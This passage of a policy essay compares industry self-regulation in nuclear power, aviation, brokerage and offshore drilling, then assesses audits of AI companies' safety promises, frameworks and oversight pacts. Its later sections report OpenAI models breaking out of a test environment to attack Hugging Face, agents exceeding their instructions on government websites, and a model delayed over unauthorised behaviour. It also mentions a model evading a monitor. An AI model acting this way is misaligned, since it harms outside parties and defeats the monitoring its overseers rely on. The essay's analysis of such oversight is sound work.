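The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has the most formal powers of the four. A 1938 law allowed stockbrokers to form associations that would discipline their members under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The brokers founded one the following year, and in 2007 it merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA. Firms that deal in securities with the public must join, and FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms.

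FINRA examines every firm periodically, and riskier firms more often. It can demand any relevant record or testimony, and it can expel a firm or bar a broker who refuses. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, its largest penalty to date. Members' fees fund this work, and FINRA also keeps the fines. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals. Unlike INPO, FINRA publishes its disciplinary decisions, and anyone can look up a broker's record.

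Critics have doubted FINRA's independence since long before it took its present name. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers on Nasdaq, the stock market that FINRA's predecessor owned and policed, hardly ever quoted odd eighths of a dollar for most of the leading stocks. Prices then moved in eighths, so avoiding the odd ones kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter or more. On 1,000 shares, a quarter gap cost an investor $250, while a gap of an eighth would have cost $125. Federal investigators obtained recordings of dealers scolding colleagues who had narrowed the gap. In 1996 the SEC found that the dealers had too much influence over the association and that it had neglected to police them. The SEC ordered it to spend $100 million on better enforcement.

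Peer pressure held the dealers to a practice that cost the public money, because every dealer profited from the wide gap. In nuclear power, it protected the public because an accident at one plant would have hurt every utility.

After 2007 FINRA's board had more public members than industry ones, but a 2009 internal review found that the organisation had failed to follow up warnings about Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors about $7 billion. The SEC had suspected Stanford since 1997 and had done no better. In a 2019 study of financial advisers, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and that 44 percent of those who lost their jobs over it were working in the industry again within a year. The study was possible because FINRA publishes the records.

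FINRA's members complain that it has too much power. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not use that power without supervision.

In 2004 the SEC also tried a much looser arrangement, a voluntary programme under which the largest investment banks assessed their own risks. Bear Stearns and others badly underestimated the danger from falling house prices. In 2008 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

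### Oil drilling

In offshore drilling, the American Petroleum Institute (API) both lobbied and wrote the safety standards, two jobs that the nuclear utilities had separated. In 1991 the Minerals Management Service, which then both leased the seabed and policed drilling on it, was considering action on how companies managed safety. The API asked it to wait until the industry had written its own standard, and the agency agreed. The first edition appeared in 1993 and, as Oil Change International's *api is compromised says deepwater report* points out, did not cover drilling rigs. In the 2000s the API resisted plans to make safety management systems compulsory. The government made them compulsory in the autumn of 2010.

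By then the Deepwater Horizon rig had exploded while working on BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The accident that April killed eleven people and spilled more than four million barrels of oil. The commission concluded that the API's lobbying compromised its ability to set reliable drilling standards. An industry representative told it that the standards had become the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could already meet. Economic theory predicts this drift towards what the least willing member will accept. Because the government copied many of the standards into its regulations, the regulations were weak too. No meaningful federal rule covered cement testing, and the cement that the contractor Halliburton prepared for the Macondo well had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests.

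BP's 2009 sustainability review reported that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. Those figures mostly reflect everyday accidents, such as falls, and are a poor guide to whether a well will blow out.

On the day the commission's report came out, the API's director for drilling, Erik Milito, accused the commission of casting doubt on "an entire industry based on its review of a single incident" (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). But the commission had also counted 79 losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009. It also found that between 2004 and 2009 offshore workers died at more than four times the rate in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

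The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling proposed a safety institute separate from the API and every other lobby group. The institute would audit companies, have them report their scores to their boards and insurers, and undergo an independent evaluation after five years. If the evaluation went well, the government might make membership a condition of drilling. The commission expected the institute to differ from INPO because nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, while rigs move between very different wells and oil companies guard their technology from competitors. Claims Journal (2010) reported that William Reilly, a co-chair of the commission, had said earlier that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation.

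In March 2011 the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside the API. The institute responded to doubts about this by saying that its separately funded standards and certification arm would run the center (quoted in McIntyre, 2011, *A New Oil Industry Safety Group Controlled By The Oil Industry*). Separate accounts keep lobbyists from spending the safety budget, but they don't give the center the independence from the institute that the commission had asked for.

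The center shares lessons from accidents and publishes its members' combined safety figures. Federal rules require offshore operators to have accredited firms audit their safety systems, and the center, a branch of the industry's main lobby group, decides which firms to accredit. It is the only body the government recognises for this role, according to *Safety first, safety always* (Winter, 2022), an article by an API employee.

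*Making Offshore Operations Even Safer* (Green, 2015), an API post, highlighted the center's first annual results, in which members reported no deaths, no losses of well control and no large spills in 2013. The regulator counted three deaths and nine losses of well control across all American offshore operations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2013. Non-members may have had all of those accidents, but figures that leave them out make the industry look safer than it was.

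The same gap appears in later years. Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog by a former federal offshore official, counted twelve occupational deaths from 2020 to 2024. The center's reports included three of them. Five of the omitted deaths occurred in 2022 at facilities whose operators were not members. The blog credits the center with strengthening companies' safety systems, but calls for an independent body to collect the data and for all operators to take part. Transocean, which had owned the Deepwater Horizon, was among the drilling contractors outside the center.

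The official record since 2010 is mixed. The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) shows that the rate of lost well control fell to zero by 2017 but in 2021 reached almost twice its 2013 peak. There were four events in 2021 and nine in 2013, so crews must have worked far fewer hours on wells in 2021, and one or two events more or fewer would have changed the rate a great deal. No worker died in American offshore oil and gas operations in 2023 or 2025, according to Bud's Offshore Energy. That is an achievement, but the industry had also gone two decades without a major disaster before 2009.

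After the spill, the government broke up the Minerals Management Service, partly because its missions conflicted, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces New Agency Unifying BOEM and BSEE* explains. In July 2026 the Interior Department put leasing and safety back into one agency. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that Democrats and environmentalists saw this as a reversal of the reforms. The department said the merger would improve oversight and safety.

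### The four compared

| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Brokerage | Oil drilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | INPO, 1979 | NASA reporting system, 1976, and a joint safety team | FINRA, 2007, with roots in 1939 | Center for Offshore Safety, 2011 |
| Membership | Compulsory in practice, through insurance | Voluntary | Compulsory by law | Voluntary |
| Money | Dues per reactor | Government and airlines | Members' fees and fines | API and dues |
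| Access to data | Two weeks on site, plus plant records | Staff reports and airlines' flight data | Any relevant record on demand | Members' own figures |
| Penalties | Low grades, dearer insurance | None, since reporters get protection | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No fines |
| Public supervisor | NRC | FAA | SEC | Interior Department |
| What the public sees | Almost nothing about single plants | Reports without names | Disciplinary records | Combined totals |
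| Notable failure | Davis-Besse, 2002 | Washington collision, 2025 | Nasdaq dealers, 1990s | Missing deaths and non-members |

Only the oil industry kept its safety body inside its lobby group, and that body has the least power over its members. But oil drilling also differs from nuclear power in its regulator, its competition and the variety of its sites, and four cases are too few to show which difference mattered. INPO and FINRA may also have succeeded because each worked alongside a public agency that could put a firm out of business.

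Long periods without a disaster are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. No American power reactor has had a meltdown since 1979. If the yearly chance of a meltdown were 2 percent, the industry would still have a 39 percent chance of 47 years without one. If INPO and the NRC had halved the risk, that chance would be 62 percent, only about 1.6 times as high. Near misses such as the one at Davis-Besse are more frequent and so provide more evidence, but much of the nuclear industry's information about them is confidential.

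People also tend to study the cases that worked. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found that such efforts are rare. The Deepwater Horizon commission described one that failed. Electric utilities had opposed regulation of the toxic ash from coal plants, and their industry group offered a voluntary plan instead. The Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it. The dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants that INPO inspected. Its nuclear business was closely inspected by peers while its coal business had only a loose voluntary plan, which suggests that the arrangements matter as well as the managers' attitudes.

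### Lessons for AI companies

In the Oxford paper *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power. They use these to make five recommendations for industry consortia, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and two for national regulators. Their central claim is that voluntary initiatives can use companies' expertise to reduce the risks of frontier AI without burdening the companies excessively.

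The nuclear and aviation histories support the point about expertise. INPO's inspectors understood plants because many of them ran one, and pilots know about mistakes that no radar records. "Voluntary" describes these systems less well. Utilities joined INPO freely in 1979, but by 2010 they could hardly leave without losing their insurance. Pilots report freely, but mainly because the FAA waives penalties, which no consortium of companies could do. An AI consortium that copied the peer visits and confidential reports without the insurance pressure and penalty waivers would be more like the Center for Offshore Safety.

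Brokerage and oil would have been harder tests for the eight lessons. The Nasdaq dealers had expertise and strong peer pressure, and used both against their customers. The oil industry studied INPO closely but did not copy its separation from lobbying or its power over members. Both cases are relevant to AI, where the leading companies compete directly and guard their methods. Nuclear utilities in 1979 mostly served separate territories, so an engineer from one could read another's logs without learning anything that would win customers. Because AI companies do compete for customers, the FINRA-like body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning would probably need its own examiners rather than staff on loan from competitors.

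AI is also inherently harder to inspect. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) argues that comparisons with aviation are imperfect because AI capabilities change quickly and people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about whether an aircraft is airworthy. INPO could compare emergency shutdowns across a hundred reactors because everyone agreed on what counted as one.

Incident reporting probably transfers best to AI, since it needs no agreed measure of a model's overall safety. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) proposed confidential databases in which AI staff could raise concerns. Staff would first need to know what to report. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) credits its co-author Ortega with suggesting that developers decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents. A pilot who strays from an assigned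 altitude knows at once that something has gone wrong, but an engineer who sees a model evade a monitor during a test may call it an incident, a bug or an interesting result. A company that decides afterwards can choose the least embarrassing label.

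## Audits of AI companies against their own promises

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights (the files that hold a trained model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-made sound and images, report what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

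### Thirty yes-or-no questions

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues divided the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for answers in documents the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company controlled the evidence about itself.

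The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI got 25 points out of 30 and Apple got 4. Two of the researchers each marked all 480 answers independently and agreed on 363. They gave a point about half the time, so they would have agreed on about 240 by chance. Their marking was not exact, so OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic means very little, but its lead over Apple is far too large for differences in marking to explain.

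Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with eleven companies scoring zero. (The paper lists Palantir among those zeros but gives it full marks in its detailed scores, which would raise the average to 23 percent.) A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence, so a company may have kept its promise without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The version that the first seven companies signed also covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that never built one could argue that it had no promises to keep.

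The scoring was inconsistent about promises that didn't apply to a company. The eight companies that made no sound or image models all got full credit for marking such content, which gave Cohere 4 of its 13 points. But companies that build few or no models got zero for failing to protect model weights.

The weighting also favours public reporting, which accounts for seven of the 30 questions, while red-teaming and the protection of model weights together account for six. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises them, but only five published safety evaluations. If each of the eight promises counted equally, the average score would fall to 49 percent, but the same six companies would still lead.

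### Secrecy as a defence

Companies say that they cannot describe their security in detail without helping thieves. When OpenAI (2025) reported on its voluntary commitments before an international AI summit in Paris, it mentioned access controls and penetration tests, and said it had described "high-level details" of how it secures its research supercomputers. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about how companies protect model weights could undermine that protection. But Anthropic disclosed that it runs an insider-risk programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed that they control access to a secure research environment, so other companies could evidently publish that much.

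The defence doesn't explain the low scores on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, because a reward scheme that nobody has heard of will attract no reports. The average score there was 34 percent, and half the companies got zero.

Companies can also share non-public information with an inspector, as nuclear utilities do with INPO. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

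### Did membership of the Frontier Model Forum help?

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The table shows these averages, calculated from the published scores.

| Commitment | Six Forum members | Ten other signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 100% | 88% |
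| Information sharing | 83% | 35% |
| Public reporting | 81% | 54% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 75% | 10% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 43% |
| Red-teaming | 67% | 17% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 50% | 27% |
| Protecting model weights | 44% | 0% (10% with Palantir's full marks) |

Some of this gap comes from the scoring. The researchers gave a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, and mostly gave it for Forum membership. But one point out of 30 is only about 3 percentage points, and the gap is 34 percentage points.

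The Forum may also have helped its members keep their promises, since it publishes technical reports partly for that purpose. But the gap between members and non-members is widest on rewards for reporting flaws, which a company can offer without joining an association. The members are large or well-funded firms building the most capable models, and such firms would probably have employed red teams anyway. Studies of Responsible Care had the same self-selection problem, except that the better performers joined the Forum.

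Early signers also averaged higher scores, at 69 percent compared with 45 percent for the companies that signed in September 2023. But six of the seven early signers are the Forum's members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, about the same as the weaker late signers. Inflection is a poor test case because Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024.

Scores from before and after a company joined the Forum would help to separate the two explanations. Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, would have suited this comparison, but the audit scored each company only once. Both scored 67 percent, the lowest of the six. Those scores fit equally well with the Forum improving its members slowly and with weaker companies joining later.

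### The frameworks promised in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had also signed at the White House. All sixteen promised to publish, before the Paris summit of February 2025, a framework explaining what level of severe risk they would not accept and how they would stay below it. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

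The simplest check is whether a company has published its framework. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025. By mid-2026, two of the original signatories, Mistral of France and Z.ai of China (formerly Zhipu), had not published a full framework.

It is harder to judge what the frameworks commit a company to. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists the subjects such policies cover in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including conditions for halting development, but gives no scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

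All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept, and they tended to use words that can't be measured, such as "severe". Seven scored zero on internal audit. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about serious steps such as pausing development, and they often didn't make clear who would make the final decision. Some had also weakened their frameworks over time without explaining why.

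The low scores partly reflect how demanding the criteria are. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 54 percent, so nearly half of the marks are for things that no AI company has put in writing. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and one of them was also the lead author of the scheme that supplied the criteria. A more lenient scheme would raise the median. But a company would have a weak case for calling the criteria unrealistic, because its competitors have already made commitments that together would earn more than half of the marks.

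A framework also doesn't show whether the company follows it. California's SB 53 addresses this by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. The fines give companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also a reason to write them vaguely, because a promise to consider something is hard to violate.

### An index with a point of view

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. It covers nine companies and uses evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, including press reports, results on safety benchmarks, and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

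The index reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger limit, some of them because competitors might not pause. All four had promised in Seoul not to develop an unacceptably dangerous model, and that promise did not depend on what competitors did. The companies' worry is reasonable, since a careful firm that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But if each company will stop only when the others do, the pledge restrains nobody until they all agree to stop, and none had committed to stop first.

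The institute campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, and this affects what it measures. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The panel includes the founder of Encode, the advocacy group that attacked Anthropic's draft bill, and Robert Trager, who co-wrote the Oxford paper that defends voluntary initiatives, so its members have differing views. The reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much one severe reviewer affected a result.

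The ranking, however, doesn't depend heavily on existential safety, the Future of Life Institute's main concern. This area covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, and no company got better than a D+ in it. Dropping it would raise Anthropic's average by about a quarter of a grade point and leave the top four in the same order. Anthropic also came first in SaferAI's evaluation and second in the White House audit. The auditors read many of the same documents, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual companies' claims, and it did not try to assess how companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this.

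### Watermarks that fade

Outsiders can test some promises directly. In the White House audit, companies scored 92 percent for marking AI-made sound and images, their best result by a wide margin. A company could earn those points by publishing evidence that it had a marking system. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) checked whether the marks survive ordinary use.

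The researchers tested one Google system for text and three Meta systems for sound, images and video. They generated five samples from each system and altered every sample in two ways, for example by paraphrasing a text or changing the speed of a recording. For text and sound, the detectors recognised 9 of the 10 originals but only 1 of the 20 altered versions. For images and video, they recognised all 10 originals and 19 of the 20 altered versions.

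The test was small, and for text and sound it used publicly available models instead of the companies' commercial products. The White House promise covered sound but not text. It called for "robust" methods, and a watermark that disappears when someone speeds up the recording does not fit that description well. Image and video watermarks did much better, so the test does not suggest that all watermarks are ineffective.

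Nemecek and colleagues warn of symbolic compliance, in which a firm adopts the outward form of a rule without achieving its purpose. They explain that even a well-meaning firm might do this, because announcing a watermark is an easy way to improve its reputation, while a strong watermark that anyone can detect may drive users to a rival that doesn't mark its output. Publishing the detector also helps people who want to evade or forge the mark. No official standard specifies how much editing a watermark must survive, so a firm with a weak one can still claim to comply. The carmakers' braking pledge avoided this problem by specifying a test.

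### Companies that adopt AI

Most companies that use AI never signed any of these pledges, so auditors can check only whether they admit that AI carries risks. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked for such admissions in the public documents of 200 companies: the 100 largest in the world by stock-market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. Language models helped find and classify the relevant passages, and people checked the results against a list of 24 AI risks.

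Among the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62 percent, plus or minus about 8 points. Companies that acknowledged risks mostly named familiar ones, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent mentioned discrimination, but only 15 percent mentioned misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Almost none mentioned dangerous capabilities or companies racing at the expense of safety, which a panel of 272 experts had rated among the most severe risks.

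This fits what Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found in American annual reports, where companies dwelt on legal and competitive risks. The new study also covers websites and policy documents, where companies are freer to discuss harm to others, but many still didn't discuss it. Here too, silence doesn't prove neglect, and some of these companies may hardly use AI. The researchers invited 178 of the companies to correct the record, and only 16 replied. The sample also leaves out developers that had not gone public by December 2025, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which discuss misalignment at length.

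The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and some of the research group's other funders were among the companies studied. The results were still unflattering. Saeri and colleagues want standard disclosure of AI risks, and they cite greenhouse gas reporting as a precedent. After Britain required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 percent relative to similar firms elsewhere in Europe. But emissions can be measured, and a rule that only required companies to mention AI risks might produce more of the boilerplate already found in annual reports.

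### What the documents missed at OpenAI

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with many outside testers. That same month, the public learned that OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up.

The New York Times reported in September that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, carried by Business Standard, 2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times saw the messages, but the claim that OpenAI added no extra security afterward comes from the employees. Outside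 researchers also told the newspaper that they had found bugs exposing staff communications and that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and acts promptly, but acknowledged that it needed to improve faster, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article.

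An audit of published documents could hardly have found this. The index counted how many kinds of test a company ran and who else took part, but a company can run more tests than its rivals and still monitor them poorly. A framework would not have settled the argument between the employees and the executives either. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets up an internal safety group to recommend safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. David Robinson helped draft the framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve model releases, and auditors had been scoring documents he helped produce. He resigned that autumn. According to 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), he wrote that the company rushed from one launch to the next without the care he thought necessary.

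The other evidence from September is more favourable to OpenAI. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The model was due out in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), so the decision had a downside for OpenAI, unlike most of the promises that auditors score.

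The delay shows that internal tests can stop a launch at OpenAI, but not that they reliably do. The announcement came the day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House, and two months after the Hugging Face attack had made another failure far more damaging for the company. Neither pressure existed in the spring. Outsiders also don't know what standard the model had to meet, so they can't tell whether earlier models would have met it.

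The company also stopped training its most advanced models that month. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after a disclosure on 25 September that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. It was the second halt in three months. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and gives a different trigger, a research model that had gained limited internet access. Both accounts may be accurate if the company stopped work first and announced it later, but nobody outside the company has a log that would settle the matter.

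Employees are the other source for such facts. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three, who told NPR that the company was punishing them for speaking out on safety or for working with outside researchers (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders can't judge who is right, but either way, the dismissals may make other employees more reluctant to talk to an auditor.

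OpenAI made some checkable claims in its November account. It said that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An inspector inside the company could test the second claim by timing a halt, but nobody can test it from a published document. The Joint Commitment's signatories have agreed to hire outside auditors, and whether those auditors can test the claim will depend on the access they get.

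## The AI industry's own safety bodies and how they are designed

At the end of 2026, the AI companies already had one association, the Frontier Model Forum, and three of them were planning a second body with more authority. Within ten weeks that autumn, several had also signed two sets of pledges, one at the White House and one that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. The companies were still working out how much access to give outsiders. An auditor who wanted to measure how long an emergency halt takes at OpenAI, for example, would need the company's permission.

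### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They fund the nonprofit through fees, and their representatives govern it. Only firms that build frontier models can join, so companies that adapt those models for hospitals or banks have no vote.

When the Forum started in 2023, an OpenAI spokesperson said that it would work with policymakers but not lobby them. American tax law does not require this of a business association, which can lobby as much as it likes for its members' common interests, whereas a charity can lose its tax exemption by lobbying too much. The promise limits the members little, because they employ their own lobbyists. It still has some value, because the staff who write about dangers don't also have to defend the members' position on a bill, as the oil industry's standards-writers had to.

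The promise not to lobby also leaves an association free to influence rules through written comments, because federal law on lobbying disclosure does not count a written comment in a public proceeding as lobbying. The Frontier Model Forum's website has a section for its public comments.

The Forum divides its work into biological, cyber and nuclear risks, the security of AI systems, and the safety frameworks that companies publish. It issues briefs and technical reports on these subjects. It also runs a fund for outside safety researchers, which announced new grants in December 2025.

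In March 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about flaws that outsiders could exploit, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and worrying new capabilities. The agreement probably works best for attacks from outside. If a researcher at Google finds a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards, it often works on competitors' models too, and sharing it reveals nothing about how Google trained its own. By contrast, a company whose model has escaped its test environment has much less reason to share the details.

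The Forum published an update on this sharing in February 2026, but the warnings themselves go to members, and the public learned about that year's escapes from the companies. The Forum helps willing companies do better, but it does not inspect or fine its members and has no means of dealing with an unwilling one.

### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed a two-page document at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, called it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Both names refer to the same agreement, as the two accounts list the same six companies and the same four points. When the White House set deadlines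 in December, some reporters linked them to the accord and others to the Joint Commitment.

"Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general, so the accord isn't limited to systems more intelligent than people. In a separate executive order that day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

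The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign, and no Chinese developer signed either.

The companies agreed to set up four layers of control. Staff monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and try to keep it from hacking into other systems. A separate internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of each company's board receives reports from all three groups and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

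American companies with publicly traded shares control their accounts in much this way, because Congress tightened the law after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Until then, accounting firms had largely reviewed one another. Around the time of the collapse, Deloitte gave a clean report to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. In 2002 Congress created a public board that inspects auditors and can fine them. The Joint Commitment has the layers but no such board, so nobody checks its auditors.

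In December, the companies accepted dates for these steps, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. None of these deadlines requires an auditor to finish any work, so a company could meet them all before its auditor had examined a model.

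The auditors will also be in place a month before the standards, which is awkward. Each company writes its own minimum standards, so six auditors may apply six different tests. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to work out common standards, which would solve this if they agree on strict ones.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no penalty for breaking it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, described the December deadlines as binding but added that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

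A public promise can still become enforceable, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers about its own conduct. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges over its tracking of users of Apple's Safari browser, including a charge that it had misrepresented its compliance with an advertising industry code. But someone has to bring the case, and Duball noted that when Trump listed the agencies that would pursue misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

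The Joint Commitment does have merits. Its 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor gives a yes-or-no test of whether a company has complied, which few of the companies' 2023 promises did. Congress was deadlocked over AI in the autumn of 2026, and the companies could hire auditors faster than it could pass a law. Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the document in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but noted that it left some questions about frontier AI unanswered.

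The dates would also suit a company hoping to prevent legislation. A new Democratic-controlled Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, and the companies will be able to show it their new auditors. This is weak evidence of motive, since the end of the year is an ordinary deadline. The accord itself acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### What an outside auditor would need

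The word "auditor" can mean anyone from an accountant who reads a company's policies to a specialist who attacks its models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a demanding version of the job, in which outsiders verify a developer's claims about safety and security using deep but secure access to information the developer does not publish.

Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. An auditor at the lowest level examines particular systems for a limited time and relies on the company for much of the information. An auditor at the highest level checks continuously, using methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them. They recommend the first level as a starting point for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They also want to stop companies from shopping around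 for a lenient auditor.

Auditors working at different levels could all truthfully report that they had examined a claim, such as OpenAI's that it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds, but their checks could differ greatly. An auditor at the lowest level might read the log of a past halt and interview the engineers who ran it. One who had to rule out deception would order a halt without warning and time it.

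The Joint Commitment does not set a level, and its signatories choose their own auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors from organisations that test models, including METR and Apollo Research, which stand to gain from a bigger market for audits. But rules against shopping around for auditors would bind those organisations as well as the developers.

### The Dumfries House Principles and the EU code

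Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the ten Dumfries House Principles in early December 2026. LaCasse reports that King Charles had invited the developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and that the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that runs conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text.

The signatories promise to make models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. Other principles concern fairness, prudence, human dignity and the environment. The principles brought in Microsoft, which had not signed in Washington, and employees may quote them to their managers. But it is unclear whether they bind anybody, and without a defined test for a principle such as prudence, it is hard to show that a company has violated it.

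Signing the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but the obligations it covers are law. The EU's AI Act requires all makers of general-purpose models to document them, and makers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks. Independent experts wrote the code to explain how companies can meet these requirements, after consulting about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that it does. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

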